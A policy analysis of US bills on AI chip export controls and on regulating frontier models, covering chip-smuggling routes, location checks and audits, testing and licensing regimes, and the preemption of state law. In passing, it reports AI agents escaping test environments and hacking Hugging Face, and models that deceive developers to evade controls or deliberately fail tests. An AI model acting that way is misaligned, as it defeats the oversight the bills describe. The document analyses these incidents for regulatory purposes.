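Suppose a cloud company in southern Malaysia orders 1,000 servers with eight Blackwell chips each. Its registered owners are Malaysian. The servers arrive and stay in their boxes for three months. The company then secretly sends 600 of them, containing 4,800 chips, to a buyer in Guangzhou.

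The best chance to stop this is when the order is placed. Under the rule of 16 November, the supplier needs a license, so BIS can ask who will use the servers and whether the buyer has any real customers. The AI OVERWATCH Act would add nothing, and Congress would receive no notice, because the buyer isn't Chinese on paper. If investigators could show that a Chinese parent company controlled the buyer, the ban would apply.

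Electronic tracking doesn't work while the servers are in storage because the chips are switched off. An audit could reveal missing servers, but auditors can be fooled. Prosecutors allege that the defendants in the Super Micro case used dummy equipment to pass audits, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* adds that they allegedly used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another. To detect such swaps, an inspector would have to turn on a random sample of machines and check the identity of the chips inside.

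Once the buyer in Guangzhou switches the chips on, location software could expose the move. One method is to send a chip a message from a trusted computer near where the chip is supposed to be and time the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometers away. Guangzhou is about 2,600 kilometers from southern Malaysia, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Network congestion can also delay a reply, so a slow one doesn't prove that the chip is in China, but a reply within 5 milliseconds would rule it out.

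The buyer would probably keep the chips offline, so 4,800 chips would fail to respond to location checks. Investigators would then know which company to question, but that wouldn't bring the chips back. The checks therefore work mainly by making it hard for the same company to buy again.

The Malaysian company could also leave the servers where they are and rent them to a Chinese developer, and every location check and audit would still show them in the right place.

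| Measure | At the order | In storage | Moved to China | Rented to a Chinese company instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| License rule of 16 November | Could stop it | Misses it | Misses it | Separate rental limits could stop it |
| AI OVERWATCH sales ban | Misses it without a known Chinese parent | Misses it | Forbids a move that is already illegal | Misses it |
| Congressional review | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
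| Chip Security Act, location checks | No effect | Misses it | Could reveal it | Misses it |
| Chip Security Act, audits | No effect | Could catch missing servers | Could catch missing servers | Misses it |
| Remote-access provision | No effect | No effect | No effect | Could stop it |

Smugglers can also get AI chips through sales inside the United States, which all of these measures would probably miss. McGuire points out that Chinese companies may buy the chips there without a license, because a domestic sale isn't an export. Even after Nvidia blocked sales to Megaspeed, the company reportedly kept receiving chips from other customers. One possible supplier was the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US export controls. McGuire wants Congress to bar Chinese companies in the United States from buying or leasing the chips, and to require licenses worldwide for large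 sales to untrusted buyers.

### How many chips smugglers move

The most careful public estimate of AI chip smuggling into China comes from Grunewald and Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which puts the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. TBPN Digest's *Institute for Progress researcher US export controls on H20 chips were overdue* (2025) gives a secondhand figure of about 100,000, which is within that range.

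Criminal cases provide a rough check on Grunewald and Fist's range. In a March 2026 case, prosecutors accused three people of ordering 750 servers worth $170 million, or about $227,000 each. The Super Micro case involves servers worth $2.5 billion. At the same price, that would be about 11,000 servers, or about 88,000 chips over 2024 and 2025 if each server held eight. The true number could be half that if many of the servers were newer, more expensive models, and prosecutors have not proved the allegations. Still, a single scheme of that size would suggest that the bottom of the range is too low.

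No comparable public estimate exists for 2026, and McGuire writes that the scale of smuggling "remains unknown" even after Huang's testimony. Smuggling may well have become more important to China since 2024. Over a million H20s went there legally that year, TBPN Digest reports, but the United States restricted the chip in April 2025. CNAS (2025), the think tank that published Grunewald and Fist's paper, therefore expected smuggled chips to make up a larger share of China's new computing power. Washington later allowed some legal sales again, which would have reduced that share if China had let its companies buy freely.

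### The argument for tighter controls

The case for the bills depends on three claims: that a chip shortage holds back Chinese AI, that chip diversion is large enough to matter, and that the new tools would reduce diversion.

FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favors strict controls, calls China's lack of advanced chips "the central bottleneck" keeping it from overtaking the United States in AI. McGuire argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, cannot catch up with Nvidia.

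Skeptics reply that developers can adapt. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* points to DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that built highly capable models despite limited computing power. It also notes that Western controls during the Cold War delayed the Soviet bloc's access to technology but did not prevent it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chip controls alone won't stop China from developing advanced AI.

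This objection is a good reply to anyone who promises to stop Chinese AI, but delaying it can also be valuable. McGuire gives the example of encryption, some of which the National Security Agency warned in early December was threatened by AI advances. Replacing it takes years. If the American lead were two years instead of one, far fewer systems would still be vulnerable when Chinese models reached the same level.

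Nvidia argues that export controls help China in the long run. According to AP, its CEO, Jensen Huang, said last year that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad". In Nvidia's view, the controls leave those chipmakers a market to themselves, which Huang valued at $50 billion, and they can spend the profits on catching up. If Nvidia could sell in China, developers there would come to depend on American technology.

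The argument is plausible for an ordinary market, but Beijing is already keeping American chips out to build up its own suppliers, and would probably continue to do so if Washington allowed more sales. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require the government to study this question, including whether China would make fewer chips of its own if it could buy American ones. The bill would freeze sales before the study is finished, which makes sense only if a few months of lost sales do less harm than a few months of exports.

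On the second claim, even the median estimate of chips smuggled in 2024 is much smaller than the 880,000 chips that Commerce has approved for sale. A critic could fairly say that Congress is targeting smugglers while the government licenses more chips than they supply. But smugglers can supply Blackwells, which no license now covers, and sell to buyers who could not get approval. According to Lawfare, McGuire would go further than the bills and end all AI chip exports to China.

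The weakest claim is that the tools would work. BIS would have to write the tracking rules, read the audits and follow up when chips disappeared. CNAS (2025) described the bureau as chronically understaffed and said it mostly punished violations after the fact. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government about $12 million through 2031. That is a small sum for overseeing a trade in which one alleged scheme was worth $2.5 billion, and Congress would have to provide the money separately.

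Tracking might also put off honest customers. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoors. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that built-in enforcement features could give foreign competitors an opening. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, makes the broader case against harming the chip industry. His *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) argues that the defense bill should pass without the chip provisions.

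Nvidia's plan to make smaller cloud companies abroad use its tracking software weakens the commercial objection, because it suggests that Nvidia expects most of them to accept tracking. A legal requirement would also cover AMD and other American competitors, so customers couldn't avoid tracking by switching to another American supplier. Chinese suppliers could still offer chips without it, but they remain well behind Nvidia and would have to produce enough for export as well as for customers at home.

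## The three bills to regulate frontier AI models

Three bills would change how American companies test their AI models or decide to release them, unlike the chip bills, which would affect who can get the hardware to train a powerful model. The three are the FRONTIER Act from Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat; the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat; and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican.

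All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ on who does the testing, whether a company needs permission to release a model and who pays when a model causes harm.

The sponsors mostly cite the summer's break-ins by AI models, not Nvidia or the November outages. Rep. Sara Jacobs complained in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

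### Five ways to regulate a model

A disclosure rule makes a developer publish or report information, such as its safety plan, test results or serious accidents. It does not require the model to be safe, so a company that honestly reports a dangerous model has complied. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

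In an independent audit, an outsider checks a company's work against a standard, and the audit's value depends on that standard. If the standard is a safety plan the company wrote itself, a clean audit may show only that the company followed its plan.

A binding standard is a requirement that the government writes and the company must meet, such as a limit on how much help a model may give someone trying to build a weapon. A company that does not meet the standard breaks the law even if it has disclosed everything.

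A license goes further than a standard because the company must wait for the regulator's approval. Standards can exist without licenses. American carmakers, for example, certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards and sell them without prior approval.

Liability applies after something goes wrong and makes the developer pay the people it harmed. It can cover dangers that nobody thought to test for. But it gives too little protection against a disaster that would cost more than the developer is worth.

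All three bills would let the government block a model. An emergency order to do so resembles a product recall more than a license, because the company may go ahead unless the government steps in.

### What each bill would do

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stage | House bill from July, revised in November | Senate bill from 3 December | House discussion draft |
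| Main tools | Disclosure and audit | License and audit | Binding standards, government testing and liability |
| Models covered | Those that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Advanced AI models | Frontier models |
| Regulator's powers | License auditors, set minimum contents for safety plans, issue emergency orders | Approve or refuse a release | Set standards, place evaluators in companies, limit how fast capabilities grow |
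| What is tested, and when | Private evaluators assess the biggest developers' safeguards on an ongoing basis | Private evaluators assess models, which need approval before release | Government evaluators test models before internal use and before release |
| How to block a model | Temporary order after a finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Refuse approval | Commerce secretary blocks the release or issues an emergency order |
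| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order; willful defiance is a crime | — | Civil penalties, plus liability to third parties |
| Start dates | Main rules due 180 days after enactment | — | Emergency orders almost immediately, most other measures after 18 months |

A dash marks a point that Hashim and colleagues leave out of their comparison of the bills. They also give no size threshold for MONITOR or SAFE and no amounts for SAFE's penalties.

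The FRONTIER figures describe the July bill and come from the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The November revision may have changed some of them. The July bill defines a frontier developer as any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. One Nvidia H200 chip, running at 40% of its published 8-bit speed, would take about 4,000 years to perform that many. A company with 16,000 chips could do it in three months, at a cost of nearly $90 million if each chip rented for $2.50 an hour.

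The developer's duties grow with its size:

- Every frontier developer must report serious safety incidents to the government. It must also publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks no later than the day it deploys the model.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending must also publish a safety plan, follow it and undergo a compliance audit every year.
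- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending must also hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private evaluator that holds a government license and can see the company's unredacted records at any time.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) targets "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: provided help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer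 or user.

The evaluator has to judge whether, given a company's precautions, the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent evaluators could disagree, for example because one expects more from the model's medical uses. The regulator can set minimum requirements for the contents of a safety plan, but not for how safe a model must be. Hashim and colleagues therefore call FRONTIER the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards.

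Schiff introduced MONITOR on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill also relies on private evaluators, but adds a full licensing system. In September, Schiff had called putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas he had heard (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). SAFE comes closest to that idea, although its monitors would work for the government.

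### A model that fails a test

Suppose one of the largest developers plans to release a model in ten days. A test then shows that the model gives people without scientific training far more help toward making a biological weapon than they could find online. The company adds a filter that blocks most such requests and wants to keep its release date.

Under the FRONTIER Act, failing the test would not in itself be a violation, but the company would have to report the risk to the government and cover it in the model's public report. It could redact details that might help an attacker. The company's evaluator could review the test results and decide whether the filter was adequate. If the evaluator decided the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary.

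The secretary could then stop the release with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip both if the danger was too imminent to wait. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. A company that defied a provisional order for its full length could face a penalty of up to $450 million for a single violation.

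If neither the evaluator nor the secretary acted within ten days, the company could release the model.

Under MONITOR, the company would miss its release date unless the regulator approved the model in time. The regulator could wait while the evaluator checked the filter, without having to show that the danger was imminent. The company would have to persuade officials that the model was now safe enough.

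Under SAFE, government evaluators would have tested the model before the company's employees started using it, so they would probably have found the problem earlier. The company would have to meet the government's safety standard, and the secretary could block the release if the model still seemed unacceptably dangerous. But if this happened in the first 18 months after the bill became law, most of that system would not exist yet, so the secretary would have to rely on an emergency order.

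In all three cases, the result would depend largely on whether officials judged the model with or without its filter. The filtered model might pass, but anyone who stole the model could run it without the filter. The July FRONTIER bill therefore requires large developers' safety plans to cover the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

### Evaluators inside companies

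SAFE would station government evaluators at AI companies, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Evaluators who work on site every day can notice problems that they would miss on scheduled visits.

The main advantage for AI is access to models the public has never seen. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during an internal safety exercise, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have covered them. SAFE requires tests before internal use as well as before release. The July FRONTIER bill also lets the secretary restrict a model's development or internal use, but only in an emergency.

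Testing before internal use might still have been too late in that case, because the agents escaped during a test. Evaluators would need to check the test environment before testing the model. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor of the July bill, had seen this gap and was pushing for containment rules.

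Resident evaluators can also grow too close to the people they supervise, particularly if they hope to work for the company later. The government could reduce this risk by rotating evaluators between companies and restricting the jobs they can take afterwards.

### Liability for what a model does by itself

SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, meaning anyone who has no contract with the developer. Hugging Face was a third party in this sense when OpenAI's agents attacked it.

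Existing law fits such cases badly. Hacking laws generally apply to people who break in on purpose, but OpenAI's agents could attack someone without any employee intending it. A victim could sue for negligence, but would usually have to prove that the developer had been careless, and the company would hold most of the evidence. How much SAFE would help depends on whether victims would still have to prove carelessness.

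Liability also gives a company more reason to spend on safety. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million of damage to other people. If the developer must pay for the damage, the developer can expect to lose an average of $5 million a year, so it should be willing to spend up to that amount annually to remove the risk. It has much less reason to spend if it expects to pay nothing.

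This reasoning fails for the worst outcomes, because a company worth $50 billion can lose no more than that, whether its model causes $100 billion or $10 trillion in damage. Liability is therefore useful alongside testing when the risk is an accident like the Hugging Face breach, but it is a poor substitute for testing when a model could help start a pandemic.

### Limits on how fast capabilities grow

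The most unusual part of SAFE covers "pacing", or controlling the speed of AI development. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, could require companies to set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The bounds could instead apply to the inputs used to build a model, such as computing power. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that this power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

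A limit on computing power is the easier of the two to check, but it doesn't cover gains in training efficiency, which can account for much of the progress. Suppose CAISI lets a company use twice as much computing power for its next model as for its last one. If the company has meanwhile made training three times as efficient, the effect is the same as using six times as much computing power with the old methods.

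A limit on capabilities avoids this problem, but a company would have to pause training at intervals to test the model, and stop if it had improved too much. The regulator would also need tests that a company couldn't easily fail on purpose.

Greg Casar's planned ban on recursive self-improvement has a similar definition problem, which SAFE handles by leaving the details to an agency, CAISI. CAISI could change its rules as the technology changed, without waiting for Congress. It could also do very little, because SAFE would permit it to set limits but not require it to.

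George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed another, milder House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*). It would track how well frontier systems can do AI research on their own. A regulator would need that kind of information before it could set a sensible limit.

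### The coalition's minimum demands

On 16 September, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders about AI legislation. The signers included Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies. Senators were then negotiating a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws.

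The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), made three minimum demands. It called for the government, not the companies, to set binding and enforceable safety standards. It also called for mandatory independent evaluation, including before companies use a model internally, and for Congress to set a federal minimum that states could exceed.

SAFE is the only one of the three bills that clearly meets all of these demands. It would set government standards, require tests before internal use, and leave stricter state laws in place. Its sponsors call it "a floor – not a ceiling". The letter also asked for transparent evaluations, but evaluators who work inside a company will see much that it wants to keep secret. To meet that demand, the government would have to publish at least a summary of the evaluators' findings.

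MONITOR meets the demand on state laws and provides for independent evaluation. Its licensing system is binding, but how strict it is depends on the criteria for granting a license. If an official could approve a model without applying published criteria, the decision would bind companies without holding them to a real standard.

FRONTIER does not meet the first demand. The revised bill now leaves stronger state laws in place and keeps mandatory evaluation. But the July version required continuing evaluation only for the very largest developers, and the evaluator reviewed the company's precautions as a whole. It did not require anyone outside the company to test each model before the company's employees used it.

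### How the FRONTIER Act changed between June and December

FRONTIER began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published on 4 June. The draft also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI publicly opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

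On 23 July Trahan, Obernolte and four colleagues introduced only the part on frontier models as H.R. 9925. The group had three members from each party (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, the sponsors changed the draft by dividing developers into three tiers, cutting the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, and dropping the protections for whistleblowers.

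The sponsors also expanded the definition of a serious incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* had noted that the June definition left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. The July bill includes such cases if they show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

The July bill narrowed the override of state laws but did not remove it. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. Rep. Jay Obernolte presented this as an advantage, and his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* promised "a uniform national standard" in place of a patchwork of state rules.

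Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. By 4 December, the bill no longer overrode stronger state laws or carried Obernolte's name. Trahan has said that she and Obernolte are still talking.

The election explains the revision at most in part. The coalition had asked for the same change in September, and stronger state laws were already on the way in October. But the revision came 16 days after Democrats won the House, and the win may have made Trahan more willing to give up Republican support for the bill.

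The bill's reputation changed even more than its text. In July, Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI audits, called it the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. Less than five months later, it was the least demanding of the three main bills.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes Politico's report. The draft has a lot in common with the July FRONTIER bill. Both define catastrophic harm as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Both also give outside evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent danger.

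The draft covers only risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' controls, while FRONTIER also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and several serious crimes.

The largest difference is in how the government would block a model. Under FRONTIER, the commerce secretary would issue an order, which the company could then challenge. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court first. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

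Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that signed the coalition letter, objected that the draft didn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He said the bill made him "viscerally angry". In the example of the failed weapons test, the department would have ten days to build a detailed case and win it. Unless the court granted a temporary order, the company could then release the model before the judge had ruled.

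Critics also questioned the evaluators' independence. FRONTIER requires evaluators to hold a government license, while Anthropic's draft lets them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". Both bills let developers choose their own evaluators, and Anthropic's draft lets developers pay them as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. An evaluator known for being strict could still lose customers, though FRONTIER's licensing requirement makes it possible to remove lenient evaluators.

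The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so Congress would have to pass any stricter rules later. Hashim calls this "indefensible" given that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks AI might achieve full recursive self-improvement in 2027.

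Anthropic defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" it had promoted since June. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, conceded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough". *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company promised to revise it. Cimino also suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

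Hashim credits the draft with several improvements over the July FRONTIER bill, including good rules on company security and ways to handle containment failures and automated AI research. The last two were among the main worries of the summer, and FRONTIER dealt with them only partly.

One reasonable argument for involving a court is that an administration could block the models of a company it disliked, and two leading American models had already become unavailable for 18 days in June. But Congress could guard against abuse without making a court decide first. FRONTIER's orders expire, the secretary has to justify them at a hearing, and Congress receives a copy of each one. The July version also makes such an order the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which would limit the informal pressure companies face now.

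The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is more afraid that the government will enforce rules against it than that the government will be unable to enforce them against everyone. The draft supports this reading, because nearly every safeguard in its blocking procedure protects the developer.

### Objections to the bills

The most common worry about licensing is delay. If a review takes 60 days and a company finishes a new model every 90 days, customers would spend two-thirds of each cycle waiting for a model that already exists, including hospitals and security teams that could do good with it. This objection applies most to MONITOR, which blocks a release until the regulator acts. Congress could set a deadline for the regulator to approve or refuse the model. It could also treat a missed deadline as approval, but that would bring back the main weakness of FRONTIER, which is that a dangerous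 model can be released because nobody acted in time.

The added delay may be smaller than it seems if companies already feel obliged to go through the government's voluntary review. A published procedure with a right of appeal might even be quicker than an unpublished one.

A second worry is that rules will burden small developers and protect large companies that can afford lawyers. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the July FRONTIER bill, replied in a statement released by Rep. Lori Trahan's office that the bill was aimed at a handful of companies, not startups. The thresholds support that claim, since a startup would need to spend tens of millions of dollars on a single training run before the lightest duties applied, and the costly ones begin at $1 billion in development spending.

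The July bill would let the regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them. As training becomes more efficient, a company will be able to build an equally dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the regulator could do nothing about it under the bill. SAFE's effect on small companies depends mostly on liability. A startup might be able to afford to file reports but not to face a lawsuit over something its model did.

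Critics also doubt that the government has enough expertise. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July bill creates its main regulator, an under secretary of commerce for AI security, in a single line of the definitions. That official would have 180 days to write the rules for safety plans and for licensing evaluators. The June draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, according to LawAI, but the sponsor's summary of the July bill lists no equivalent funding.

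Using private evaluators reduces the number of experts the government has to hire, but the government still needs enough of them to tell good evaluators from bad ones. The July bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on whether the evaluators are independent of the industry. SAFE would need far more government staff, who would have to understand models as well as the people who built them do and would probably earn much less.

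Even well-paid experts may lack reliable methods for evaluating models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised this objection to a policy blueprint that OpenAI published in June, which also relied on evaluations and audits. The objection applies to all three bills. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a model that passes may still have abilities the testers failed to bring out. This is a reason to combine testing with incident reports and liability, which don't depend on predicting every danger. It is a weaker reason to have no tests, since a failed test is a clear warning.

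SAFE's most serious practical problem may be its timing, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest weakness. If Congress passed SAFE in March 2027, its standards, resident evaluators and limits on growth would mostly start in September 2028. If Clark is right about recursive self-improvement, the power to slow it down would begin after it had happened.

The sponsors can reply that the emergency orders would start almost immediately, and that a regulator needs time to hire people and write standards that survive a court challenge. The second point is fair for the standards but less convincing for incident reports, since California, New York and Illinois already have incident-reporting laws that Congress could copy. Six leading companies have also agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December.

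FRONTIER would start sooner than SAFE, with its main rules due in 180 days. Congress could combine the two by putting FRONTIER's reporting and audits into force first and adding SAFE's standards when they are ready. If SAFE became law after 20 July 2027, most of it would take effect under the next president.

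## State law, Senate votes and the president's veto

To become law in 2027, a frontier AI bill has to pass the House, get past a filibuster in the Senate, and then win President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Democrats can pass a bill on their own only in the House. They need Republican support for the other steps, and Republicans have most often asked for preemption of state AI laws in return.

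### From a ten-year moratorium to a federal floor

Suppose a federal law gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, and a state law gives them 24. If the federal law is a floor, a developer covered by the state law must still report within 24 hours. If it is a ceiling, 72 hours is enough everywhere and the state can't enforce its shorter deadline. A moratorium on state laws can go further, because it can block state rules without replacing them with a federal rule.

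The House voted for a moratorium on state AI laws on 22 May 2025, as part of Trump's budget bill. It would have barred states from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025). In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas and Bernie Moreno of Ohio supported a ten-year moratorium. Moreno argued that AI "doesn't understand state borders" and that the Constitution gives the federal government authority over interstate commerce, according to JD Supra's *President Trump Signs AI Deepfake Act into Law*.

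Other Republicans objected to the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a congresswoman from Georgia, said the budget bill could penalize conservative parts of the country for passing AI laws, and pointed to a letter from 40 state attorneys general opposing the moratorium, The National (2025) reported. Josh Hawley wanted states "to be able to try out different regimes", according to Built In's *How Trump's 'Big Beautiful Bill' May Harm AI Development in the US*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and Trump signed the rest of the bill three days later.

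Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress by signing an executive order in December 2025 that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the order relied on lawsuits and the threat of withholding federal money. California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

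The threat had little visible effect. Only the Justice Department met the agencies' deadline of 11 March 2026, by setting up a task force to sue states. By late June the Commerce Department still had not published its list of "onerous" state laws, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in mid-June that the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding money. State legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than the year before.

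The June 2026 House draft from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte was narrower than the 2025 moratorium. It proposed a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, but not on laws about how people use one. In return, it offered federal safety rules. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, still called preemption a "generational mistake" that would make federal standards a ceiling rather than a floor, Roll Call reported. His group had begun running advertisements against it in Trahan's home state that week.

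Congress has since gradually moved away from overriding state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, and a Senate draft in September both included a smaller override. Bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled by the end of that month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). By early December, none of the three frontier bills would override stronger state laws.

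### The state laws at stake

The table shows what the June draft would have done to six state laws. Most of the details come from a question-and-answer document that Trahan's office released with the draft. Under the December bills, all six laws would remain in force wherever they are stricter than the federal rules.

| State law | What it covers | Effect of the June draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Safety and transparency at frontier developers | Federal rules would replace it |
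| New York's frontier safety law | The same | Federal rules would replace it |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same, with outside audits | Federal rules would replace it |
| California AB 2013 | Public summaries of training data | Override |
| California SB 942 | Watermarks on AI content | Override in part |
| Texas HB 149 | Building or using AI for certain harmful purposes | Unclear, because it covers both development and use |

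Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. The draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. States would have kept a role in enforcement but could no longer have written stricter rules.

Illinois's AI law matters most to the negotiations over federal rules. Global Relay's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026) described the law in July as bipartisan and the strongest in the country. Before it passed, Obernolte had been offering federal transparency rules in exchange for a moratorium on state laws. Hashim, in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, argued that Illinois had made that offer untenable, because safety advocates would no longer accept a federal deal without outside audits. In his view, each stricter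 state law forces opponents of regulation to concede more to get state laws overridden, so they would have done better to settle a year earlier.

### Why Republicans may still ask for an override

The case for one national rule is that a company can't easily build a different model for each state. In the first half of 2025, 38 states adopted more than 100 AI laws, according to Built In. A developer that sells nationwide may follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, which would let California's legislature set policy for Texans, who can't elect it.

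This argument is stronger for businesses that use AI than for frontier developers. An employer that screens job applicants in 30 states may face many different rules on hiring software. A frontier developer faces a few state safety laws with a similar structure, and can probably satisfy most of them by meeting the strictest. Yet the June draft overrode state laws on AI development, which are fewer and more alike, and left state laws on AI use in place.

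Overriding state law also gives Congress something to offer companies in exchange for federal standards. Companies can adopt safety plans and hire auditors without a new law, but only Congress can reliably free them from state rules. A Republican senator who votes for federal standards that the industry dislikes could point to the override as what companies got in return. The December bills would add federal duties and leave all the state ones in place.

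The FRONTIER Act's record suggests that the override attracted votes. Obernolte, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana joined Trahan in releasing the June draft. As of early December, no Republican had signed on to the revised bill, according to Hashim and colleagues, but Trahan had published it only on 19 November, so some may still join.

Adding an override of state law to win Republican votes could lose Democratic ones. Suppose a bill with a federal floor has the support of all 56 members of the Democratic caucus and two Republicans, two votes short of the 60 it needs. If an override wins 12 more Republicans, the bill can lose up to ten Democrats and still have 60 votes.

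A short override, or one limited to state rules that duplicate federal ones, might lose fewer Democratic votes. But Democrats now have less reason to offer any override, because they won governorships and hundreds of state legislative seats in November and can expect more states to pass AI laws while Congress debates.

### How many Republican votes a bill needs

Late wins in Alaska and Mississippi brought the Democratic caucus in the Senate to 56, including two independents, against 44 Republicans. In the House, Democrats have 260 seats and Republicans 173, and two seats are still undecided. The table assumes that every member votes and every Democrat votes yes.

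| Step | Votes needed | Democrats have | Republicans needed | Share of all Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass the House | 218 | 260–262 | None | — |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 | 9% |
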